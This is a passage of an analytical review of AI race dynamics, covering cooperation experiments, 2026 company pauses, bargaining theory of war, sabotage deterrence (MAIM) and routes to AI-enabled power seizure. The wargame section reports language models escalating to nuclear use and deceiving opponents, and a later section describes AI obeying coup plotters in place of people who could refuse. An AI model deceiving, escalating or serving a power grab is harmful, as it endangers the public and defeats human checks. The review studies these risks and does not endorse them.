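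*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people cooperate when they don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a catastrophe. Each person in a group of ten had 20 chips to contribute or keep. When groups knew they needed at least 150 chips to avoid catastrophe, about eight in ten contributed enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, almost every group contributed so little that catastrophe was certain or nearly certain.

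If people know the threshold, holding back one chip may cause the catastrophe, but if the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding one back raises the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Catastrophe cost each person €15, so one more chip was worth about 15 cents to the giver, less than the €1 that the more expensive chips cost. It was worth about €1.50 to the whole group of ten, so people still had a common interest in paying.

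AI developers are closer to the second version of the experiment, because none of them knows exactly where the safety threshold is. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do know, so the experiment suggests that restraint will be harder in practice than in the model, even if everyone agrees that a catastrophe would be terrible.

Inequality can also make restraint harder. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used a version of the Milinski game with a 50% risk and fixed payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 per round. In unequal groups, three people paid €4 per round and three paid nothing, leaving them with €28 and €40 respectively. Some groups could also announce non-binding plans for how much they would give.

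| Starting position | No announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Talk helped unequal groups most, although the sample was small, with ten groups per version. The groups that overcame their inequality tended to be those whose richer members gave more, as Olson might have expected. The rich may have less reason to give more if they can escape the danger. *Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster in the climate change game* (Burton-Chellew, May and West, 2013) found that groups did especially badly when the poorer members also faced the greater risk.

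These participants were risking tens of euros and couldn't take over the market if a rival held back. The experiments can show which conditions make cooperation easier, but their success rates are weak evidence of how often companies would cooperate.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In 2026, leading AI companies began to talk openly about slowing down. More than 1,300 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories didn't control their employers' budgets, so the letter committed nobody to slow down.

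During the summer, some slowing followed the test incidents. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to racing drivers behind a safety car, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again. The company said the pause would last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

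On 12 September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which had access to internal data and staff.

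Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. This is a problem for the idea that openness supports restraint, because rivals need to know how fast a company is moving, but explaining how it does so could help them speed up.

Amodei announced a more concrete step on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and related work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security progressed too slowly.

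Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and now keeps each newly trained frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article critical of the plan, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

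Anthropic chose this delay voluntarily, after weakening a promise that might have required one. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits both race models, in which a firm without a lead gains little from stopping alone. The later delay shows that a company may still slow down when its rivals are close.

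Other developers kept releasing models. OpenAI released two new models in November, as Mowshowitz notes in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced developer. If that is right, a pause by one company reduces the danger only when that company would otherwise have been the most advanced.

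### Agreements and proposed laws

Amodei wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it. UA.News reports that under the testing principle, a regulator could also block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

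OpenAI responded to the November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. It had also suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A shared measure could help to solve the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg found, because companies could agree on a measurable limit even if nobody knows where the danger starts. This would work only if they could check each other's scores and respond when a company crossed the limit. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI was also allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators.

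The only collective agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to monitor their models and have their safety controls checked. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

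On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

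| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter | An appeal to the US government that binds no company |
| Amodei's five principles | A proposal for legislation |
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause | Dropped in February |
| Anthropic's training delay | In effect until at least January |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | In effect as a company rule |
| OpenAI's training pauses | The company released new models in November |
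| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December and minimum standards by 31 January |

The accord provides some of the monitoring that Ostrom considered essential, but its published terms contain no penalties and don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. A signatory could therefore keep every promise and still race its competitors. Anthropic's delay does limit speed, but it covers only one company, which can end it at any time.

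### Does restraint protect incumbents?

An agreement among market leaders to slow down can look like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's second essay. He argued, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, that companies rich enough to hire many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. He also said that Amodei had thought a lot about how to control AI but not about how to control the officials who would enforce the limits.

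The companies' interests give grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks before the essay, so it could afford auditors and delays that might ruin a smaller company. An expensive licence could also keep out new rivals that would hold prices down and expose the leaders' mistakes.

Supporters can reply that a speed limit on the most advanced models mainly burdens the companies already in front. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower races to catch up, which narrows the lead. A waiting period that applied only to models advancing the frontier could have the same effect. Le Pogam's objection applies more strongly to rules that make it costly to approach the frontier.

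The same model also shows when firms would want to slow down for profit alone. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from an equal advance by its rival (α is greater than β). With no danger, two level firms in the earlier example would earn 0.5 by racing and 0.4 by pacing, so they would have no reason to form a cartel. If each firm lost more from its rival's progress than it gained from its own, both could gain from a joint slowdown even when the technology was safe. A regulator would then need independent evidence of danger, because companies acting as a cartel would support a pause even without any danger.

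Amodei argues for legislation because he thinks voluntary restraint will not spread to every company. This is a sound reply to the claim that pauses are useless, but it doesn't address the complaint about who writes the rules. Congress could reduce that problem by exempting developers well behind the frontier, letting newcomers use publicly funded testers, and keeping current and recent company employees out of the agency that sets the limits.

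## Does concentrated power make conflict more or less likely to escalate?

An agreement to slow down is a bargain, and rivals who can't reach a bargain sometimes fight. Political scientists have studied this mostly in wars between states. They have argued for decades about whether peace is more likely to last when rivals are equally strong or when one is far stronger than the rest.

### Why rivals fight although fighting is costly

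War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why leaders who know this don't agree beforehand on the division they expect the war to produce. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. If A became stronger, this range would move in A's favour but stay just as wide. An unequal balance of power is therefore not enough to explain a war.

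Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal. One is that leaders know more about their own side's strength and resolve than the other side does, and can gain by exaggerating both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Suppose Russia had put Japan's chance at 10%, with the same stakes and costs as before. Japan would have refused anything less than 40, and Russia would have offered no more than 20. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by describing its army, because Russia had no reason to believe the description. Revealing the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

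Uncertainty about the cost of war can lead to war even when both sides agree on who is likely to win. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and A makes a single demand. War would cost A 10, and A thinks it is equally likely to cost B anything from 0 to 40. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to refuse and fight. A does best by demanding 15 more than B would accept if war cost B nothing, and B then fights 37.5% of the time. A demands 65 if it has a 50% chance of winning, and 85 if it has a 70% chance. The risk of war is the same in both cases because A demands more when it is stronger.

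Powell (1996) gets a different result in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* by letting either state leave things as they are. In his model, the risk of war depends on the gap between what each state already has and what it could expect to get by fighting. Suppose each state has 50 and would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. If A has a 55% chance of winning, it expects 45 from war and B expects 35, so neither attacks. If A has an 80% chance, it expects 70, and B has to give up at least 20 to satisfy it. B may offer too little if it doesn't know how much A would lose by fighting. But if A already had 80, neither state would gain by attacking, even though power would be just as unequal. In this model, concentrated power is dangerous when the stronger state's share of the benefits is too small for its power.

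### A declining power that prefers to strike now

Fearon's other reason is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that this problem explains long wars better than private information does. Of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After that long, each side usually knows the other well. Learning more can even make war more likely. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and moved towards war as it became more confident that it could not accept them.

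The problem is most serious when power is about to shift. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year for ten years. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on. A war destroys a fifth of the remaining income, and the winner takes the rest.

| Outcome | Declining state's total | Rising state's total |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 560 | 240 |
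| A 70–30 split that lasts all ten years | 700 | 300 |
| The best the declining state can get by waiting | 496 | 504 |

Both states would prefer a permanent 70–30 split to war. But from next year, the rising state could expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 900 = 504 from fighting and only 270 from keeping to the split, so it will then insist on at least 504. Even if the rising state gives up all of the first year's income, the declining state can get at most 100 + (900 − 504) = 496 by waiting. The declining state can expect 560 from attacking now, so it attacks, although neither state has misjudged the other.

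In this example, the declining state attacks only if its rival's chance of winning will rise from 30% to more than about 61% in one year. If that chance rose by five percentage points a year until it reached 70%, the declining state would do better to make concessions as it weakened. Gradual growth in a rival's strength is therefore less dangerous than a sudden jump. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power produce the same problem in several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars.

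Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

A concession can cause the same problem if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. A rising state may be able to avoid a war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by compensating each other for territorial gains.

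### The security dilemma

The security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself makes another less safe. If one state buys missiles to deter an invasion, its neighbour may see a threat and buy missiles too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones.

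Fearon objects that the security dilemma can explain an arms race but doesn't by itself explain a war, because frightened states still have a reason to bargain. The dilemma can prevent a lasting bargain if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose A and B are disputing territory worth 100, and A has a 65% chance of winning it if A attacks first but only a 40% chance if B does. If each side's losses from fighting would be worth 10, A needs at least 55 to prefer peace to attacking first and B needs at least 50, so no division satisfies both. If the losses would be worth 15 each, A needs 50 and B needs 45, so a deal is possible.

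Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often reduces the number of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) also contradicts the usual view, finding that wars seem to have been less frequent when offence had a greater advantage, as in the unusually peaceful nineteenth century. One explanation in his 1995 article is that offensive weapons can make total defeat more likely, which gives a cautious state more reason to avoid war. But much else in European politics changed at the same time as weapons did, so this is weak evidence that offensive advantages kept the peace.

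In another of Powell's explanations, an arms race can cause a war because a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy for years would cost more than trying to remove the threat. For example, suppose two equally strong states split 100 a year evenly for ten years, and each spends 15 a year on defence. Each keeps 350. If a war destroyed a fifth of the total and gave each state an even chance of taking the rest, each could expect 400. Both could therefore prefer war, even if neither expected the balance of power to change.

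### When a balance becomes dominance

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asks when rivals can coexist without a ruler above them. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Such a system can be quite orderly. His examples include miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush and gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago.

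Each contestant in his model divides its resources between production and fighting. A formula called a contest success function then uses their fighting efforts to determine how much each one holds. If two contestants put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, the ratio of their shares is (F₁/F₂)ᵐ. The exponent m, called the decisiveness parameter, measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort affects the shares. A contestant that puts twice as much into fighting as its rival gets about 1.4 times the rival's share if m is 0.5, and four times if m is 2.

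Each side in a conflict builds its forces from the resources it holds, so a gain in one round can lead to another in the next. Suppose one side starts with 55% of the resources and the other with 45%, and both always devote the same proportion of their resources to fighting.

| Round | Leader's share if m = 0.5 | Leader's share if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 60% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 69% |
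| 3 | 50.6% | 83% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 96% |

If m is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks and the rivals return to balance. If m is above 1, the advantage grows until one side dominates, even if the two started almost equal. A fairly equal division of capability is therefore poor evidence of stability unless force also brings diminishing returns.

A balance can also fail because fighting leaves the contestants too little to live on. When N equal contestants all choose their best response to each other, and a unit of resources yields one unit of either production or fighting, each puts a share m(N − 1)/(N − m) of its resources into fighting. The next table shows the result if total resources are 100 and everything not used for fighting becomes income.

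| Decisiveness (m) | Number of contestants | Share spent on fighting | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 44% | 11.1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 60% | 20.0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 71% | 5.9 |

If each contestant needs an income of 8 to survive, two can coexist at either level of decisiveness, but five can coexist only at the lower level. When these conditions fail, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way either to a hierarchy or to what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources for long. He gives the example of fish in the open sea, which don't defend territories because their food keeps moving.

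The results also depend on the formula a model uses to calculate success from each side's force. If only the ratio of forces matters, total disarmament can't last, because the first side to raise a tiny force would take everything. Hirshleifer had earlier argued that economists were ignoring an alternative, in which success depends on the difference between the two forces. A tiny force then has only a tiny effect, so peace without armies is possible. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that this alternative can produce peace, submission, insurgency or war. In its model, better weapons often lead to conflict and less often help to end it.

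Researchers have not agreed on a value of m for competition over AI. It could be above 1 if a leading developer can use its AI to improve its own systems faster than rivals can improve theirs. It could be below 1 if rivals can easily copy advances, as the short lag between closed and open models might suggest.

### Two centuries of war between major powers

The historical record has not settled whether fighting is less likely when power is balanced or when one side has a large advantage, called preponderance. Supporters of a balance of power expect equal states to restrain each other. Supporters of preponderance expect the weaker state to give in, so that the stronger one gets what it wants without fighting. Powell points out that both arguments overlook how demands change with power. A weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but its rival is also likely to demand more.

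J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the classic test in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They combined measures of population, industry and military strength into each major power's share of total capability. Their index of concentration is the standard deviation of these shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of powers. The index is 0 when all the powers have equal shares and 1 when one power has all the capability.

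This index is 0 for two equal rivals and 0.6 for one actor with 70% of the power and three with 10% each, two cases that the Herfindahl index barely distinguishes. But this index is also 0 for ten equal powers, so it can't show the effect of the number of powers.

Singer and his co-authors compared the concentration of capability among major powers with the amount of war involving them in successive five-year periods. There was more war when capability was more concentrated in the nineteenth century, but less in the twentieth. This difference remained when they included measures of how quickly capability was moving between the powers.

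Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) offers a possible explanation for the difference between the two centuries. He found that wars were least common when capability was either very evenly divided or very concentrated, and most common at some level in between. If concentration was mostly below that level in the nineteenth century and mostly above it in the twentieth, a straight line fitted to each century would slope upwards for the nineteenth and downwards for the twentieth. However, a curve fits data more easily than a straight line does, and both Singer's team and Mansfield had few major wars to work with.

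Other researchers used different samples and also disagreed. Powell's review includes work by Zeev Maoz, by Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss, by William Moul, by Woosang Kim, and by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman.

| Study | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey (1972) | Major powers, 1820–1965 | Even division safer in the nineteenth century, concentration safer in the twentieth |
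| Maoz (1983) | Disputes between states, 1815–1976 | No significant relation |
| Siverson and Tennefoss (1984) | Escalation of conflicts, 1815–1965 | Even division safer |
| Moul (1988) | Disputes between European great powers, 1815–1939 | Preponderance safer |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) | System-wide and pairwise explanations of conflict | No significant relation |
| Kim (1992) | Great-power wars, 1648–1815 | Preponderance safer |
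| Mansfield (1992) | Concentration of capability and the start of wars | Intermediate concentration most dangerous |

Researchers disagree partly because some test whether wars are more common across the whole system when a few states hold most of the capability, while others test whether two equal states are more likely to fight each other. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. This finding doesn't show that a highly concentrated system would be peaceful, because such a system can still contain two dominant states of equal strength.

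The likelihood and size of wars can also change in different ways. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) distinguishes between systems in which two states hold most of the capability and systems in which alliances form two opposing blocs. It found that wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Opposing blocs made war more likely in the twentieth century, but apparently not in the nineteenth. For the risk of severe social disruption, the size of wars matters at least as much as their frequency, since one world war can do more damage than dozens of border conflicts.

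### Why the record is hard to interpret

The years from 1820 to 1965 contain only 29 five-year periods, or about 14 for each century. With 14 independent observations, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These observations are not fully independent, because one war can last through several periods. The two world wars also account for so much of the fighting that a model may mostly describe the years before them.

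Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) estimates that the relative peace after 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the ups and downs of the earlier record. The peace that some people credit to two superpowers, one superpower or nuclear weapons could therefore still be due to chance.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because wars change the distribution of power and concentration may be a result of war. The Second World War left the United States and the Soviet Union far stronger than the other major powers. Nuclear weapons were introduced at the same time, so no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effect from the effect of having two superpowers.

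Powell's model suggests that many of these studies also left out an important variable, how states divide the benefits. If war depends on the gap between power and benefits, the distribution of power alone should have no consistent effect. *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), by William Reed and colleagues, tested this idea and found that the effect of relative power on conflict depended on the division of benefits. However, benefits such as influence are much harder to measure than troop numbers or steel production.

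Wars might be unpredictable even with perfect data. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that if uncertainty causes wars, their outbreak must be partly random. Leaders can usually observe whatever researchers can, and take it into account when they bargain. The remaining uncertainty comes from information that neither researchers nor the other side had at the time. Researchers may still be able to identify conditions that make war more likely, but they can't use statistics to predict which crisis will lead to one.

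### Movements and criminal groups that split

Conflicts inside states provide more cases. In *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (2012), Kathleen Cunningham, Kristin Bakke and Lee Seymour studied movements seeking independence or more autonomy for an ethnic group. They found that when a movement had more competing factions, the factions used more violence against the state, fought each other more and attacked more civilians from their own ethnic group.

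The proposed explanation is a dual contest, in which each faction is trying to win concessions from the state and to lead the movement. Violence can help with both. A faction that attacks the government may look more committed than its rivals, even if the attack makes an agreement less likely. The result supports the idea that dividing power makes violence worse, but a brutal government might provoke violence and also split its opponents.

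*The Structure of Success* (Krause, 2014) compares campaigns in the Palestinian and Algerian national movements, considering the strength of the groups as well as their number. Movements with one dominant group were more likely to achieve their aims, because that group expected to rule afterwards and had less need to compete for followers. Several strong groups tended to fight each other or use violence that harmed the common cause. A few tiny groups made little difference, which is one reason to measure each group's share of strength as well as the number of groups.

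The struggle for dominance can be violent, though. Algeria's National Liberation Front led the movement that won independence in 1962, but its fight with a rival nationalist group killed several thousand people. A study that starts after one group has won would include the benefits of dominance but not the earlier deaths. A more effective movement may also be more dangerous than a divided one to the state it is fighting.

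Mexico provides better evidence of cause and effect. After 2006, the government captured or killed many leaders of drug-trafficking organisations, which often broke up the groups and started fights over territory. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón et al., 2015) compared places where leaders were removed with similar places where they weren't, and found that removing a leader increased both drug-related killings and homicides in the general population. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on important transport routes.

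Most of the increase in drug-related killings came in the first six months. This fits the commitment problem well, since the loss of a leader can quickly change which groups can hold which territory. The timing also makes the study better evidence about the danger of suddenly breaking up a powerful group than about the danger of having many groups. The rise in homicides among other people lasted longer, perhaps because surviving criminals turned to robbery and extortion.

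These cases suggest that splitting a dominant organisation can be dangerous even if a world with several smaller ones would eventually be safer. They are a poor guide to splitting a technology company, because companies can usually ask a court to enforce a contract and criminal groups can't. They are a better guide to states competing over AI, which also have no such court.

### Wargames played by language models

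Governments that rely on AI for advice could make these conflicts faster or harder to control. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games where a single model controlled all eight fictional countries. The games used three scenarios: no initial crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each model played each scenario ten times, and each game lasted 14 turns.

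All five models showed some escalation, often through arms races and sometimes without warning. They used nuclear weapons in rare cases. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its results are weak evidence about the products people normally use. All five models are also long out of date.

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. No model ever chose to withdraw or give in to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

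The models also misled each other by announcing one move and then making another. Each model knew its own plans and could gain by hiding them, which makes this a very clear example of the private-information problem. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to give in. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A deadline removes the future rewards of restraint, as in the last moments of Tan's race to deploy AI.

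Twenty-one games are too few to give a reliable rate for any one model, especially because the games had different scenarios and deadlines. The models may also have responded as if the crisis were a story or a game, in which using a nuclear weapon harms no one. Game designers can make escalation look normal by listing many violent options. Payne's experiment shows that careful reasoning doesn't reliably prevent escalation in a simulation, but we can't use it to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

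Comparing language models with people helps show which results come from the models and which come from the game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and simulated the same decisions with language models. The two groups often agreed on the broad response but differed significantly on individual actions. The simulated players also behaved much the same whether the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor substitutes for a group of people with different personalities.

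None of these experiments shows whether concentrated power makes escalation more or less likely. Rivera's games always had eight countries and Payne's always had two, and the games differed in too many other ways to compare usefully. A better test would use the same crisis and the same models and change only the number of countries or their shares of military power. It could also include a rising country, since bargaining theory predicts that a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than an unequal but stable division.

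### Deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

AI could cause such a shift if it quickly gave one state a large military advantage. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack while it still can, because the rival can't convincingly promise not to use its future power.

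In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this fear as a deterrent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. A state could start with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and, if these failed, move on to physical attacks on data centres. States that expect this would not make the attempt. They think the major powers are already close to this position, and they suggest making it more stable by building data centres away from cities, stating clearly how sabotage would escalate, and allowing inspections.

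The earlier example of a declining state shows when sabotage could replace war. That state could expect 560 from attacking at once and at most 496 from waiting. Suppose sabotage reduces its payoff by 50 whether or not it works. If it works, the state permanently keeps the old balance of power and a 70–30 split, worth 700 before the reduction. If it fails, the state can no longer attack in time and gets 496, less the 50. Sabotage is then better than waiting if its chance of success is above about 25%, but better than war only if the chance is above about 56%, so a state with less reliable sabotage would still prefer war.

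Critics doubt that sabotage would be reliable. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that the threat is much weaker than that of nuclear retaliation. A country that loses a data centre may still have others, copies of its models and the researchers who built them. If an attack delays the project by only a few months, the attacker has to keep attacking while the target improves its defences.

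*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) objects that a state also has to know when to attack. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better algorithm. A state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, and one that attacks on weak evidence may start a conflict over a harmless project. Even domestic rivals often don't know how advanced a company's unreleased models are, which makes this harder to judge.

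MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires a state to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Under mutually assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack that everyone can see. Sabotage under MAIM is therefore closer to preventive war, a concern that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The target might retaliate, particularly if the sabotage killed people or damaged the power supply, and each side might then feel pressure to act first.

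Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the proposal is better than the alternatives. That comparison is fair, since the critics' objections don't remove a rival's reason to attack a project that threatens it. If states would attempt sabotage anyway, clear warnings and inspections could make a mistake less likely. But those measures would also be useful without the threat of sabotage, so their benefits are not an argument for it.

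Whether MAIM works depends partly on how concentrated AI is. A few large data centres are easier to watch and disable than hundreds of small ones, so the threat of sabotage is most credible when advanced AI needs a lot of computing power in one place. The threat also gives states a reason to hide or spread out their computing power, which would weaken it over time.

If more states are able to carry out sabotage, their rival could find the threat harder to ignore, but mistaken attacks could also become more likely, because any one state could misjudge the situation and act alone (the unilateralist's curse). Requiring the states to agree before attacking would reduce these mistakes, but it would also give the rival more time and let any one state protect it by refusing to agree.

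## Could the leading organisations seize power themselves?

States that threaten to sabotage a rival's AI fear that the rival will dominate them. But the people who control the most capable AI could also use it against their own country's institutions. Those institutions could also stop serving the public even if no one attacks them.

Discussions of this danger often don't distinguish between three routes to it. In a deliberate seizure, someone plans to take control. In economic dominance, a company or country becomes so rich that others can no longer refuse its demands. In gradual disempowerment, the public loses influence because states and firms need people less.

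| Route | Actors | Enabling condition | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate seizure | Heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies | AI does work that now requires other people's cooperation, and it obeys the plotters | Before AI with the wrong loyalties enters the armed forces and government |
| Economic dominance | The leading AI company or country | A lead that speeds up its own growth and that rivals can't copy | While others can still withhold chips, energy, customers or legal permission |
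| Gradual disempowerment | Many firms, governments and consumers, with no plotter | AI does most work better and more cheaply than people | While people's labour, taxes and votes still give them leverage |

### Why coups need so many people

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

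Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 coup attempts, of which about half failed. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains coups as a problem of coordination. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so each officer's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters therefore often try to capture a broadcasting station early, to make their victory look certain.

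A coup can succeed with few active supporters. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. But the plotters still need many people to stand aside, and afterwards they need officials, police and tax collectors to keep working.

Replacing people who could refuse to take part makes a coup easier. Suppose a coup fails if any one of 20 commanders resists, and each has an independent 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If AI that obeys the plotters replaces 15 of the commanders, only five people can still refuse, and the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent and these figures are only illustrative.

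Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders have also needed the support of boards and senior executives, much as heads of state have needed generals and intelligence chiefs. AI that carried out a leader's wishes directly could make both kinds of leader less dependent on that support.

### AI that obeys the wrong people

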